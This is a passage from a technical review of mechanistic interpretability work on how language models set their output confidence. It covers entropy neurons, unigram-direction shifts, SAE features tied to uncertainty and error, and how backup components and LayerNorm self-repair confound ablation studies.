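Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, later removed the pathway itself. They replaced LayerNorm's division by each vector's standard deviation with division by a fixed number, one LayerNorm at a time, and retrained GPT-2 briefly after each step. The resulting version of GPT-2 Medium predicts text almost as well, with a loss of 2.76 on held-out web text compared with 2.74 for a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm. The researchers then mean-ablated the three strongest entropy neurons. Ablating any of them increased the loss in the original model, but this effect disappeared in the model without LayerNorm.

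The evidence for separateness is therefore better here than in a typical dissociation. Glymour pointed out that several diagrams of the mind can fit the same deficits in patients. With entropy neurons, researchers know the diagram, and they correctly predicted from it that holding the divisor constant would remove most of the neurons' effect in some models. The mechanism also explains why the answer stays the same, so the evidence doesn't depend on failing to detect a change in accuracy. And unlike SAE features, these neurons are units of the network itself.

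However, the separate part is only six of the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP block, and the logits these neurons scale come from the same computation that selects the answer. This resembles Chater's hypothetical case of two tasks that share nearly all their components and differ in one tiny part.

Baroni and colleagues' results also suggest that calibration depends only partly on entropy neurons. Without LayerNorm, the average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's output fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The model had become overconfident, as expected, but its calibration error was still small. The increase is hard to attribute to the neurons alone, because removing LayerNorm affects every layer. Baroni and colleagues consider the increase in overconfidence large enough to suggest additional causes. The extra training had also weakened the entropy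 neurons in the control model.

### What determines the scale

A neuron can adjust how confident a model's output is without representing whether the model knows the answer. Stolfo and colleagues describe neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small as a hedge against confident mistakes. When they capped its activation at its average value, the loss fell slightly where the model had been right and increased sharply where it had been confidently wrong. In one example, the neuron was active while the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "otherapy".

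This pattern alone doesn't show that the neuron detects mistakes, because any flattening of the probabilities produces it. For example, setting the temperature to 2 halves the logits whether or not the model's answer is correct. With the earlier logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, this raises the loss from 0.49 to 0.85 if the first option is correct and lowers it from 2.49 to 1.85 if the third is correct.

Baroni and colleagues' mean-ablations are more informative, because they remove only the neuron's variation from one token to the next. Removing this variation made predictions worse, which should not happen if it were noise. The neurons therefore seem to flatten the probabilities more where flattening helps. But they could do this by tracking which text is hard to predict, without representing anything about what the model knows. For example, a surname after "Mr." is hard for any reader to guess,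 so a neuron that responded to "Mr." would improve calibration.

Researchers could test whether a neuron tracks the model's errors by comparing tokens for which the model would have produced similar logits without the neuron. If it does track errors, it should be more active on the tokens where the model's top prediction is wrong. Researchers could also match the text on how predictable it is to other models, so that general difficulty could not explain the difference.

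Entropy neurons are also an unlikely source of a model's stated confidence. Suppose a model always picks the most probable token and is about to write "80" as its confidence. If an entropy neuron only scales the logits at that point, it changes the probability of "80", but the model still writes "80". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) accordingly treats these neurons as evidence about output calibration, not about how a model computes a representation of confidence while generating an answer.

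### Repeated text and induction heads

The most detailed evidence about what drives an entropy neuron comes from repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens of ordinary text twice in a row. In the second copy, the model could predict each token from the first, so its loss and entropy were much lower. The activation of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially. When the researchers capped neuron 2378 at its average from the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. Capping two of the others slightly increased entropy, so entropy neurons don't all affect entropy in the same direction.

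The 70% figure comes from an artificial setting with long, exact repeats. In natural text with repeated runs of six tokens, capping neuron 2378 reduced entropy by up to 20%.

Induction heads, which are parts of an attention block, help models continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues disabled the three strongest induction heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token of the text, as attention heads often do when idle. Disabling the strongest one reduced neuron 2378's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Disabling either of the others alone made little difference, but disabling all three brought the activation close to its level in the first copy of the text. Disabling other heads from the same layers, which also mostly attend to the first token but don't perform induction,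 had little effect.

The neuron seems to receive a general signal that a repeat is in progress. Stolfo and colleagues removed information about the particular token by replacing the strongest head's output with its average over the second copy, and the activation fell only to about 8. But inserting this average output during the first copy had little effect, so the signal from the head is not sufficient. For neuron 2378, as for most of the six, the signal also appears to arrive indirectly, through later blocks that they did not fully trace. They call this part of the evidence preliminary.

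When researchers disable the model's induction heads and leave the text unchanged, a neuron that regulates confidence responds. The neuron could be monitoring the model's copying, or it could be tracking whether the text repeats. The experiment resembles the test of F that weakens recall while the question stays fixed, but induction heads are probably also how the model detects repetition. Disabling them therefore removes information about the text along with the copying operation, so a neuron that represents "this passage is a repeat" would react in the same way as one that represents "I am copying". Representing that the passage is a repeat would not require a second-order process, because repetition is a fact about the input.

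Neuron 2870, another of the six, fits the simpler reading. It is strongly active only over the first few tokens of a repeat, where it raises entropy. After "Mr. Smith" has appeared once, the next "Mr." may introduce someone else, so a model can learn from the statistics of text to be less confident at the start of an apparent repeat than after many tokens have matched.

Entropy neurons sometimes also change the answer when a model can copy from its context. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement followed by the same sentence without its last word, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 answered "English" from its stored knowledge. After the researchers mean-ablated 12 entropy neurons together, it answered "Japanese".

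Such switches were rare. Among the prompts that Phi-1.5 had answered from stored knowledge, 0.4% switched to the false statement, compared with an average of 0.2% when the researchers ablated random sets of 12 neurons. Among prompts it had answered in other ways, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3% for the random sets. In Llama-3-8B the corresponding figure was 6.2%. In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, ablating the selected neurons changed the category of answer for a larger overall share of prompts than ablating nearly all of 100 random sets did. The result was weaker in two other models.

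Pure scaling could not cause any of these switches, so the ablated neurons must also alter some logits relative to others. They may differ somewhat from the neurons Stolfo and colleagues described, because Tighidet and colleagues did not require large output weights, and the neurons they selected in Llama-3-8B have smaller weights than most. Still, "changes confidence but not the answer" is an approximation even for the best-understood example. Comparing overall accuracy on ordinary questions would probably miss changes this rare, especially if some of them corrected mistakes.

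### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which regulate confidence differently, by moving the output towards or away from the unigram distribution. In this distribution, each token's probability equals its share of the training text, which is a reasonable guess when a model has little information about the next token. Pythia 410M's output tends to be closer to the unigram distribution when the output's entropy is higher. Token frequency neurons shift the output by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. To check this, the researchers ablated the neurons but restored the part of the logits along the frequency direction, which removed much of the ablation's effect.

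One of these neurons surprisingly brings the output closer to the unigram distribution by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. It has this effect because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, argue that the basic unit here is a direction rather than a neuron. They found a single direction d in the output matrix that encodes the unigram distribution in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. They split the final vector y into a part along d and a remainder at right angles to it, which also splits the probability of each token w into two factors:

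$$y = \lambda d + y_{context}, \qquad p(w) \propto p_{unigram}(w)^{\lambda}\, L_{context}(w)$$

λ measures how much the prediction relies on word frequency, and L_context is the preceding text's contribution. On this account, a neuron affects this reliance only to the extent that it writes along d. In coherent passages, λ falls as the text accumulates. It stays high if the researchers shuffle the tokens, and jumps back up if they switch to a different article midway. λ therefore tracks how much the preceding text helps with prediction. That is relevant to confidence, but tracking it does not require the model to represent its own state.

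Unlike scaling, a shift along this direction can change the answer. If the second option in the first example is a common word and the shift adds 1.5 to its logit, the logits become 2, 2.5, 0 and 0, and the answer changes to the second option. Liu and colleagues found that such changes affect performance. When they reduced λ to 65% of its normal value in a small Llama model solving 1,536 school mathematics problems, the number of errors fell by 14.3%, which raises accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. Increasing λ or applying a disturbance of the same size in a random direction made the model worse. In one problem about sharing cookies, the unmodified model continued "There are 4 friends" with a comma and left out the host. With λ reduced, it continued with "invited", counted the host and got the right answer. The best setting reduced errors in all nine models they tested, but significantly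 in only two.

Ablating token frequency neurons could therefore leave accuracy unchanged on one set of questions but change it on another. Ablating entropy neurons carries less of this risk because the answer stays the same mostly as a result of arithmetic.

### Calibration outside the last layer's neurons

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) give evidence in *Calibration Across Layers* that other parts of a model also adjust its confidence. They applied the final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream after every layer, as if the model had stopped there, and measured accuracy and calibration on four-option exam questions. On humanities questions, Phi-2's accuracy was near the chance level of 25% in the early layers, began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off at layer 26. Calibration error increased until about layer 28 and then fell over the last few layers, while accuracy barely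 changed.

If this is right, the model corrects its confidence over several layers after its answer has stopped changing. But training fits the output matrix only to the last layer, so some of the apparent overconfidence at layer 28 may come from reading that layer with a matrix not meant for it. Joshi and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream along which small changes improved calibration without lowering accuracy. An adjustable scale would produce this effect, so the question, as with entropy neurons, is what determines the setting.

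Entropy neurons may also contribute little to the well-known change in calibration that occurs when post-training turns a base model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared entropy neurons before and after post-training, found largely the same neurons with similar output weights, and concluded that they cannot explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion is a little too strong. Output weights determine a neuron's effect when it is active, but post-training could change how active it is by changing the signals it receives from earlier layers. Recording the neurons' activations on the same questions before and after post-training would show whether this happens.

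## Suppressing learned features for uncertainty and error

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons by examining their weights. Patel and colleagues instead searched Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B for SAE features that are more active when the model is unsure or wrong, then suppressed them to see what changed. They concluded that uncertainty and error depend on distinct sets of features.

### Sorting answers by correctness and confidence

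The questions came from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. For each question, Patel and colleagues recorded whether the model's most probable option was right, and the entropy of its probabilities over the four options. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest entropy as uncertain, and left out the middle half. This gave four groups:

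| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A | B |
| Uncertain | C | D |

They then compared each feature's activity in group C with its activity in group A. All answers in these two groups are right, and only confidence differs. They also compared B with A, where all answers are confident and only correctness differs. They did not use group D. Both comparisons used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the values from two groups together and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. A feature passed if p was below 0.05 and its average activity was higher in the uncertain or wrong group.

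"Pure uncertainty" features passed only the comparison of C with A, and "pure incorrectness" features passed only the comparison of B with A. Mixed features, which Patel and colleagues call "confounded", passed both. Llama had 700 pure uncertainty, 255 pure incorrectness and 102 mixed features. Gemma had 7,766 pure uncertainty, 3,778 pure incorrectness and 934 mixed features.

To avoid choosing and testing features on the same data, they divided the 14,042 questions into halves. They found the features on the first half, took up to five per layer from each group, starting with the largest differences, and suppressed them one at a time. They suppressed each feature only at the last token position, just before the answer. A feature passed their screen if suppressing it reduced average entropy without lowering accuracy. They then suppressed all the passing features together on the second half.

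### Three groups, three effects

Suppressing a single pure uncertainty feature lowered Llama's accuracy by up to 10.21 percentage points. The feature with the largest effect was in layer 31, at the end of the network, and suppressing features in nearby layers also caused large losses. In Gemma, the largest loss was 8.70 points. Patel and colleagues therefore call pure uncertainty features essential.

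Suppressing pure incorrectness features had almost no effect on accuracy. Of the 137 tested in Llama, 68% produced a change close to zero, and the average change was −0.03 points. The paper calls these features inert.

In Llama, 55 of the 102 mixed features passed the screen, as did 39 of the 198 tested in Gemma. The table shows the results of suppressing these features together on the second half of the questions. The random features came from the same layers in the same numbers and had passed the same screen.

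| Model | Features suppressed | Accuracy | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| Llama | Random | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| Llama | 55 mixed | 63.01% | 0.205 |
| Gemma | None | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Gemma | Random | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Gemma | 39 mixed | 67.85% | 0.278 |

Because accuracy rose slightly and entropy fell by up to 75%, Patel and colleagues call the mixed features detrimental.

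The mixed features resemble feature F because suppressing them greatly changed the model's confidence but barely changed its accuracy. The worst pure uncertainty feature instead shows an association, because it is more active when the model is unsure and is also necessary for many of the model's answers.

### A dissociation that the screen selected

The mixed features spared accuracy partly because Patel and colleagues had discarded the ones that did not. They report what happens under other screening rules:

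| Requirement for each feature | Llama features passing | Change in accuracy | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy preserved and entropy reduced | 55 | +1.10 points | −0.619 |
| Accuracy preserved | 59 | +1.18 points | −0.618 |
| Entropy reduced | 86 | −10.78 points | −0.603 |

Only 59 of the 102 mixed features passed the accuracy requirement, so suppressing any one of the other 43 made the model less accurate. Suppressing the 86 features that individually reduced entropy lowered accuracy more than suppressing the worst pure uncertainty feature did. Mixed features are therefore not detrimental as a group.

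The pure uncertainty features are similarly varied. Of the 160 that Patel and colleagues tested in Llama, 63 passed the screen, and suppressing these together reduced entropy by 0.38 with little change in accuracy. Both groups thus contain some features that can be suppressed with little loss of accuracy and others that cannot. The contrast between "essential" and "detrimental" comes largely from describing one group by its worst members and the other by those that passed the screen.

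Using separate halves of the data prevents what *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls circular analysis, or "double dipping". If Patel and colleagues had measured the final effect on the half used for screening, features that passed the screen by luck would have inflated it. But even with fresh data, a property used to select the features can't be reported as a discovery about them. Similarly, a neurologist who admits only patients with normal short-term memory to a study can't report spared short-term memory as a finding about amnesia.

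The held-out result shows that Llama contains a set of features whose joint suppression sharpens its probabilities without lowering its accuracy. The random control shows that such sets are not easy to find by chance, but Patel and colleagues matched only the number of features, not the size of the change to the residual stream. If the mixed features are normally more active than the random ones, suppressing them also changes the residual stream more.

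Suppressing the features also helps on tests other than the one used to select them. Patel and colleagues selected features on MMLU and suppressed them on ARC-Challenge, which asks science questions, and on RACE, which tests reading comprehension. They also selected features on RACE and suppressed them on MMLU. Accuracy rose and entropy fell in all six cases, three for each model. Accuracy gains were between 0.70 and 0.81 points in Llama and between 0.16 and 0.63 points in Gemma.

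These gains are harder to interpret than the falls in entropy. Llama's gain of 1.10 points is about 77 of the 7,021 questions, and Gemma's gain of 0.20 points is about 14. Patel and colleagues don't report how many answers switched between right and wrong under suppression. If n answers switched, chance alone would produce a net change with a standard deviation of about √n. Llama's gain is significant at the usual 5% level only if n is below about 1,500, which is plausible. Gemma's would require n to be below about 50.

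### How secure the labels are

"Pure" means that a feature passed one test but not another. Failing to reach significance is weak evidence that no difference exists, especially in a small group. Group B is probably small because confident answers are usually right. If 90% of them were right, B would contain only about 175 of the 7,021 questions. Some pure uncertainty features might then be mixed features whose link with error the test was too weak to detect. To call a feature pure, researchers would need to show that its two differences differ from each other, as Crawford and Garthwaite require for patients.

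Patel and colleagues checked whether features kept their labels under a different threshold. They split the questions at the median entropy and left none out. The table shows the share of features that kept their labels.

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 38.7% | 61.1% |
| Pure incorrectness | 7.5% | 16.4% |
| Mixed | 90.2% | 63.1% |

Most of the pure incorrectness features became mixed. Patel and colleagues reply that the stricter threshold selects the cleanest incorrectness features, so the threshold can't explain why they are inert. But a feature that passed the test by accident would also be inert.

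How many did so is unknown, because Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, as they acknowledge. Suppose that 10,000 features were active enough to test and none had a connection with error. About 250 would still pass a two-sided test with a difference in the required direction, close to the 255 pure incorrectness features in Llama. The number of false positives could be much lower, depending on how many features were active. Still, classifiers that Patel and colleagues trained on the pure incorrectness features predicted errors hardly better than chance, as would be expected if those features had passed the test by accident.

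Researchers have ways to control this. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) examined the 512 most active features of an SAE on a small model reading film reviews. For each feature, Enkhbayar generated an artificial counterpart that preserved the features' correlations with one another but had no link of its own to whether the review was positive. He kept only features that predicted sentiment clearly better than their counterparts, with a threshold meant to limit false discoveries to 10%. Only 129 passed, though the other 383 may include weak but real signals.

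A simpler check would be to shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among the confident answers, repeat the search, and count the incorrectness features that appear. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a related test, running the whole analysis on a network with random weights. In its example, a language model with random weights processed 300 film reviews, and uncorrected tests found internal activity "significantly" related to whether a review was positive. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs of people.

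### Features that predict errors and features that cause them

Even a genuine incorrectness feature may accompany errors without contributing to them, so suppressing it could have no effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why a feature's activity is a poor guide to the effects of suppressing it. Data from ordinary prompts show only how the model's output varies with the activity those prompts produce. Suppression often moves the activity in a direction in which it does not normally vary, so these data contain no information about how the model will respond.

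In one example from Guo, Li and Chen, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Suppressing the feature that a statistical method ranked most important hardly changed this probability, while suppressing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They could anticipate both results from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a feature's activity.

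They also compared ways of choosing up to ten features per task in four models, including the two that Patel and colleagues used. One method used a Mann-Whitney test, and another used the gradient to predict which set would have the largest effect. On new prompts, suppressing the features chosen by gradient had the larger average effect on the log-probability of the answer in all 28 combinations of model and task. This is partly expected, since the gradient method selects for large effects. But it means that the search Patel and colleagues ran was likely to turn up inert features. Llama might have other features that do cause errors but that a comparison of average activity would miss.

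The same caution applies to a result that seems to count against feature F altogether. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, ablated 300 SAE features one at a time and measured accuracy and calibration error. Calibration error changed by an average of 0.000125, and the rise of 0.15 imagined for F is 1,200 times that. They conclude that information about correctness is spread across many features. That may be right, but they chose the 300 features for how active they were and how closely they correlated with errors in the model's probabilities, and features chosen this way can have small effects for the reason Guo, Li and Chen give. Other features may also have compensated for each ablated one.

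Feature activity is a better guide when the aim is only to predict errors. Patel and colleagues trained a classifier on three mixed features from layer 18 of Llama, and it ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.787. If Llama answered only the 53% or so of questions that the classifier rated it most likely to get right, its accuracy would be 81%. The entropy of Llama's own probabilities has a slightly higher AUROC, 0.805, so the features need not contain any information about correctness that the output lacks.

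Patel and colleagues also say that the features do much better than Llama's own decisions to abstain when "I don't know" is a fifth option. With that option, Llama answered 91.2% of the questions, with an accuracy of 63.67%. A fairer comparison is with the classifier at a similar coverage of 89.6%, where its accuracy was 65.98%, a little over two points higher.

### The difficulty of the questions

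Groups A and C contain different questions, so they may differ in more than the model's confidence. If Llama is often unsure about abstract algebra but rarely about geography, a feature that responds to algebra will be more active in C and will count as a pure uncertainty feature. Suppressing it could make the model worse at algebra, which would explain why some of these features are essential even if they don't represent uncertainty.

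Models represent how difficult a problem is. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that simple probes of a model's activity could rank problems by how hard people find them, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.87. The correlations were lower, between 0.40 and 0.64, when the probes had to predict the model's own success rate, which is a different quantity. Difficulty is also distinct from entropy. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), a difficulty probe remained informative after the researchers controlled for problem length and topic, and in two models the entropy of the first token then added almost nothing.

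The most direct way to rule out difficulty as an explanation is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with a model that produces some reasoning before it answers. A probe used the model's activity after 48 tokens, before it had stated an answer, to predict which of two attempts at a question would be right. It was correct for 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for a method that used token probabilities and features of the question. But a classifier given only the text written so far reached 75%. The difference between good and bad attempts was already visible in the text, so the probe's success does not require any hidden assessment by the model.

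Patel and colleagues could adapt this design by reordering the options, which sometimes changes a model's answer. They could then search for features that are more active when the model gets a question wrong in one order than when it gets the same question right in another.

### How suppression affected calibration

Patel and colleagues measure confidence by entropy and do not report calibration error, either before or after suppression. Their figures nevertheless put a lower limit on it. Let p_max be the probability of the model's top answer. No other option has a higher probability, so −log p_i is at least −log p_max for every option, and the same is true of the average:

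$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i \;\ge\; -\log p_{max}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_{max} \ge e^{-H}$$

This holds for each question. Because the curve e^(−H) bends upwards, its average over many questions is at least its value at the average entropy. With the 55 mixed features suppressed, average entropy was 0.205, so Llama's average confidence in its top answer was at least

$$e^{-0.205} \approx 0.81$$

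The calculation assumes that entropy is measured in nats, using natural logarithms. If Patel and colleagues used base-2 logarithms, the limit would be higher, at 0.87.

The model answered 63% of the questions correctly, so it was overconfident by at least 18 percentage points on average. Its calibration error was therefore at least 0.18, because calibration error computed over bins cannot be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. By the same calculation, Gemma's average confidence was at least 76%, while its accuracy was 68%.

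The figures for the intact model are less informative. An average entropy of 0.824 means that average confidence was between 0.44 and about 0.76. The upper limit is the value if the other three options always shared the remaining probability equally. Accuracy was 0.62, which is inside this range, so the intact model may have been underconfident, overconfident or neither. Even if average confidence had matched accuracy, overconfidence on some questions could have balanced underconfidence on others. We therefore can't tell from these figures alone whether suppression made calibration worse.

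A separate measurement suggests that calibration error did rise. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, before any training as an assistant, had a calibration error of 0.066 and an accuracy of 62.8% on MMLU. That error was calculated over all four answer options instead of just the top one. The limit of 0.18 can be converted to the same scale. If the top option receives 0.18 too much probability, the other three together receive 0.18 too little, so the total error is 0.36, or about 0.09 per option. Calibration error therefore probably rose from about 0.07 to 0.09 or more, although the two groups of researchers may have used different prompts.

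If so, "detrimental" is the wrong word for the mixed features. Patel and colleagues treat lower entropy as an improvement, but lowering the temperature would pass their screen perfectly. In the intact model, these features may be limiting overconfidence, much as neuron 2378 does in GPT-2. Researchers would have to compare the AUROC before and after suppression to find out whether the features do more than set the scale of the model's confidence.

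### Hedging as an exception to a confident default

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) reports a much larger effect with only 20 features, but on what a model says rather than on its probabilities. Mazzaccara et al. gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the clues rule out the red and white boxes, the model should say that the pencil is in the blue box. If they rule out only one of those two, it should say that the pencil might be in the blue box.

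The model handled all 150 settled stories correctly. Of the 300 open ones, it hedged correctly in 206 and wrongly made a definite statement in about 33. In the rest, it listed the possible boxes or repeated the clues, and Mazzaccara and colleagues left those answers out of their scores.

They looked for features in layers 20 to 29 with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce what an MLP block computes, turning its input into its output by way of a few active features. They corrected for the number of tests. They also chose features partly by how strongly each one pushed the output towards "is" and "did" or towards "might" and "could", which avoids some of the problem of selecting by activity alone. They then reduced the activity of the 20 top-ranked features for each kind of story, in steps:

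| Activity remaining | Open stories: hedges correctly | Settled stories: answers definitely |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 69% | 100% |
| 50% | 39% | 100% |
| 25% | 16% | 100% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |

The researchers suppressed uncertainty features in the open stories and certainty features in the settled ones. When they suppressed random features instead, the model still hedged correctly in 99% of the open stories.

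Mazzaccara and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that the model gives a definite answer by default and that the uncertainty features override it. Suppose that features active in all the stories put the logit for "is" 2 above the logit for "might", and that the uncertainty features add 5 to "might" when a story is open. "Might" then leads by 3, so the model hedges. Removing the uncertainty features restores the lead of 2 for "is", and the hedging disappears. In a settled story, the shared features produce the definite answer, so removing the features specific to certainty makes no difference. The model therefore needs no separate mechanism for certainty to produce this one-sided effect.

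The combined probability of the definite words stayed at 0.80 throughout, so the certainty features seem to contribute very little, rather than having a real effect hidden by a large margin in favour of "is". Mazzaccara and colleagues had already found this when they traced what pushes the output towards "is", so the suppression is more a confirmation than an independent test. They would have to weaken the shared features to test the default itself, and that might disrupt much else.

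The uncertainty features affect more than the use of the word "might". When Mazzaccara and colleagues tripled the features' activity in cases where the model had given an answer but should have said "I don't know", 30 of 82 responses changed to "I don't know". The same features also improved hedging in Chinese and Italian. They had almost no effect on ratings from 1 to 5, where only one of 241 overconfident responses fell below 5. However, the researchers increased the activity only in cases that the model had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall. If the same increase also made the model hedge in settled stories, the features would be better described as a general control for hedging than as a detector of open questions.

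"Accuracy" in this study means that the model's certainty matches the story. In an open story the pencil has no known location, so the researchers can't score where the model says it is. The drop from 99% to 0% is therefore a loss of appropriate hedging, and the study has no separate measure of correct answers that suppression might have left intact. Mazzaccara and colleagues also did not report suppressing the uncertainty features in settled stories, which would have shown whether the model could still work out where the pencil is.

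Hedging in these stories also doesn't require self-knowledge, because the text determines whether the clues leave one possible box or two. A closer parallel to feature F would use questions about known facts and score the answer separately from the hedge, so that "It might be Canberra" and "It is Canberra" count as equally accurate. Researchers could then suppress the 20 features and check whether the model still named the right city.

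## How redundancy and distributed coding distort ablation results

An ablation can change a model's confidence and spare its answers even if both come from the same quantity. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions by adding two pieces of evidence, a and b, which come from different parts of the network. A positive sum gives the answer "yes" and a negative sum gives "no". Confidence in the answer depends only on the size of the sum:

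$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|a+b|}}$$

On one question, a is 0.5 and b is 1.5:

| Intervention | a | b | Sum | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Yes | 88% |
| Remove b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes | 62% |
| Remove a | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes | 82% |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undecided | 50% |
| Reverse b | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | No | 73% |

Removing b, like ablating feature F, lowers confidence without changing the answer. But b is not specific to confidence, because it supplies three quarters of the evidence for the answer. The answer stays the same because a alone makes the sum positive, while confidence depends on the size of the sum. A researcher who removed a and b one at a time and recorded only answers would conclude that neither affects the answer. Removing both, or giving b the value it has on a question whose answer is "no", would correct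 that mistake.

Accuracy would also fall if a and b often had opposite signs. If a is −0.5 and b is 1.5, the model answers "yes" with b and "no" without it. Removing b lowers accuracy if the full sum is right more often than a alone on such questions. The effect on accuracy therefore depends partly on the test questions, since a and b will usually have the same sign on easy ones.

Measuring AUROC instead of calibration error does not remove the problem. Suppose b is 1.5 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the other half, a is always 0.5, and the intact model is well calibrated. That model is 88% confident on the first half and 65% confident on the second. Without b, it gives the same answers but is 62% confident on all of them, so the AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.50. A drop in AUROC therefore rules out a simple change of scale as the explanation, but not the loss of shared evidence.

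### Backups that do nothing until they are needed

In a real model, a backup may contribute nothing until another part fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a well-known example in GPT-2 Small. When the model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help it continue with "Mary". On prompts of this kind, the correct name's logit is 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing all three heads reduces this lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

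Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component, because both can have the same activity and no effect when ablated alone. They ablate each candidate head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. This method ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. However, researchers must identify the main heads before they can use it.

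Unchanged accuracy after ablating F therefore has another possible explanation. F may serve both answering and confidence, with a backup for answering only.

### Compensation by later layers

*The Hydra Effect* first measured this kind of compensation systematically in 2023, in a model with 7 billion parameters completing 1,209 factual prompts. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the leading token's logit. Late MLP blocks, which normally reduce that logit, also reduced it less. At middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

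Partial compensation can make a component that is essential for the answer look like F. Suppose the right answer leads its only rival by 3 logits, and one attention layer contributes 4 logits to that lead. Without compensation, removing the layer would leave the right answer 1 logit behind. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, the right answer still leads by 1.8 logits, so the model gives the same answer, but its confidence falls from 95% to 86%.

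*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the part of a head's direct contribution that other changes make up for when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The paper reports self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, though, it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

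Possibly 30% of this repair came from the final normalisation step. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual-stream vector, so LayerNorm divides what remains by a smaller number. If z is the original logit, D is the head's direct contribution to it, and S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, the logit changes by

$$\Delta z = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)z - \frac{S}{S'}D$$

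For example, if z is 10, D is 0.3 and S/S′ is 1.05, the logit rises by 0.185 even though the head supported that token. Rushing and Nanda examined one head of a small Pythia model on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. LayerNorm amplified the remaining logits on 91% of these tokens when they resampled the head's output, 99% when they replaced it with its mean and 100% when they replaced it with zero. They did not measure calibration, but amplification spreads the logits apart, the reverse of what entropy neurons do, so ablating a head can raise confidence even if the head has nothing to do with confidence.

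A more recent account says that later parts do not react to the damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the core's signal in steps and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the right verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution E followed a straight line:

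$$E = own + \gamma\lambda$$

λ is the strength of the core's signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when it has the opposite verdict's value. Of the 68 directions, 52 had a negative γ, so they worked against the core in the intact model and contributed more as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. The straight lines, fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1, also predicted contributions at λ = ½ and −½, usually to within about 9% of each direction's range.

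In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten testable heads on prompts like the one about Mary and John were also counterweights. This is compatible with the dormant backups that Gong and colleagues describe. If a head's own value is 2 and its γ is −2, the two cancel in the intact model, so the head looks dormant even though it is not switched off. When the signal is neutral, the head contributes 2.

On either account, ablating F measures both the loss of F and the changes that follow in later layers. Researchers can partly separate the two by fixing later components at the values they had in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues fixed the heads their method had selected in this way, removing the main heads did much more damage.

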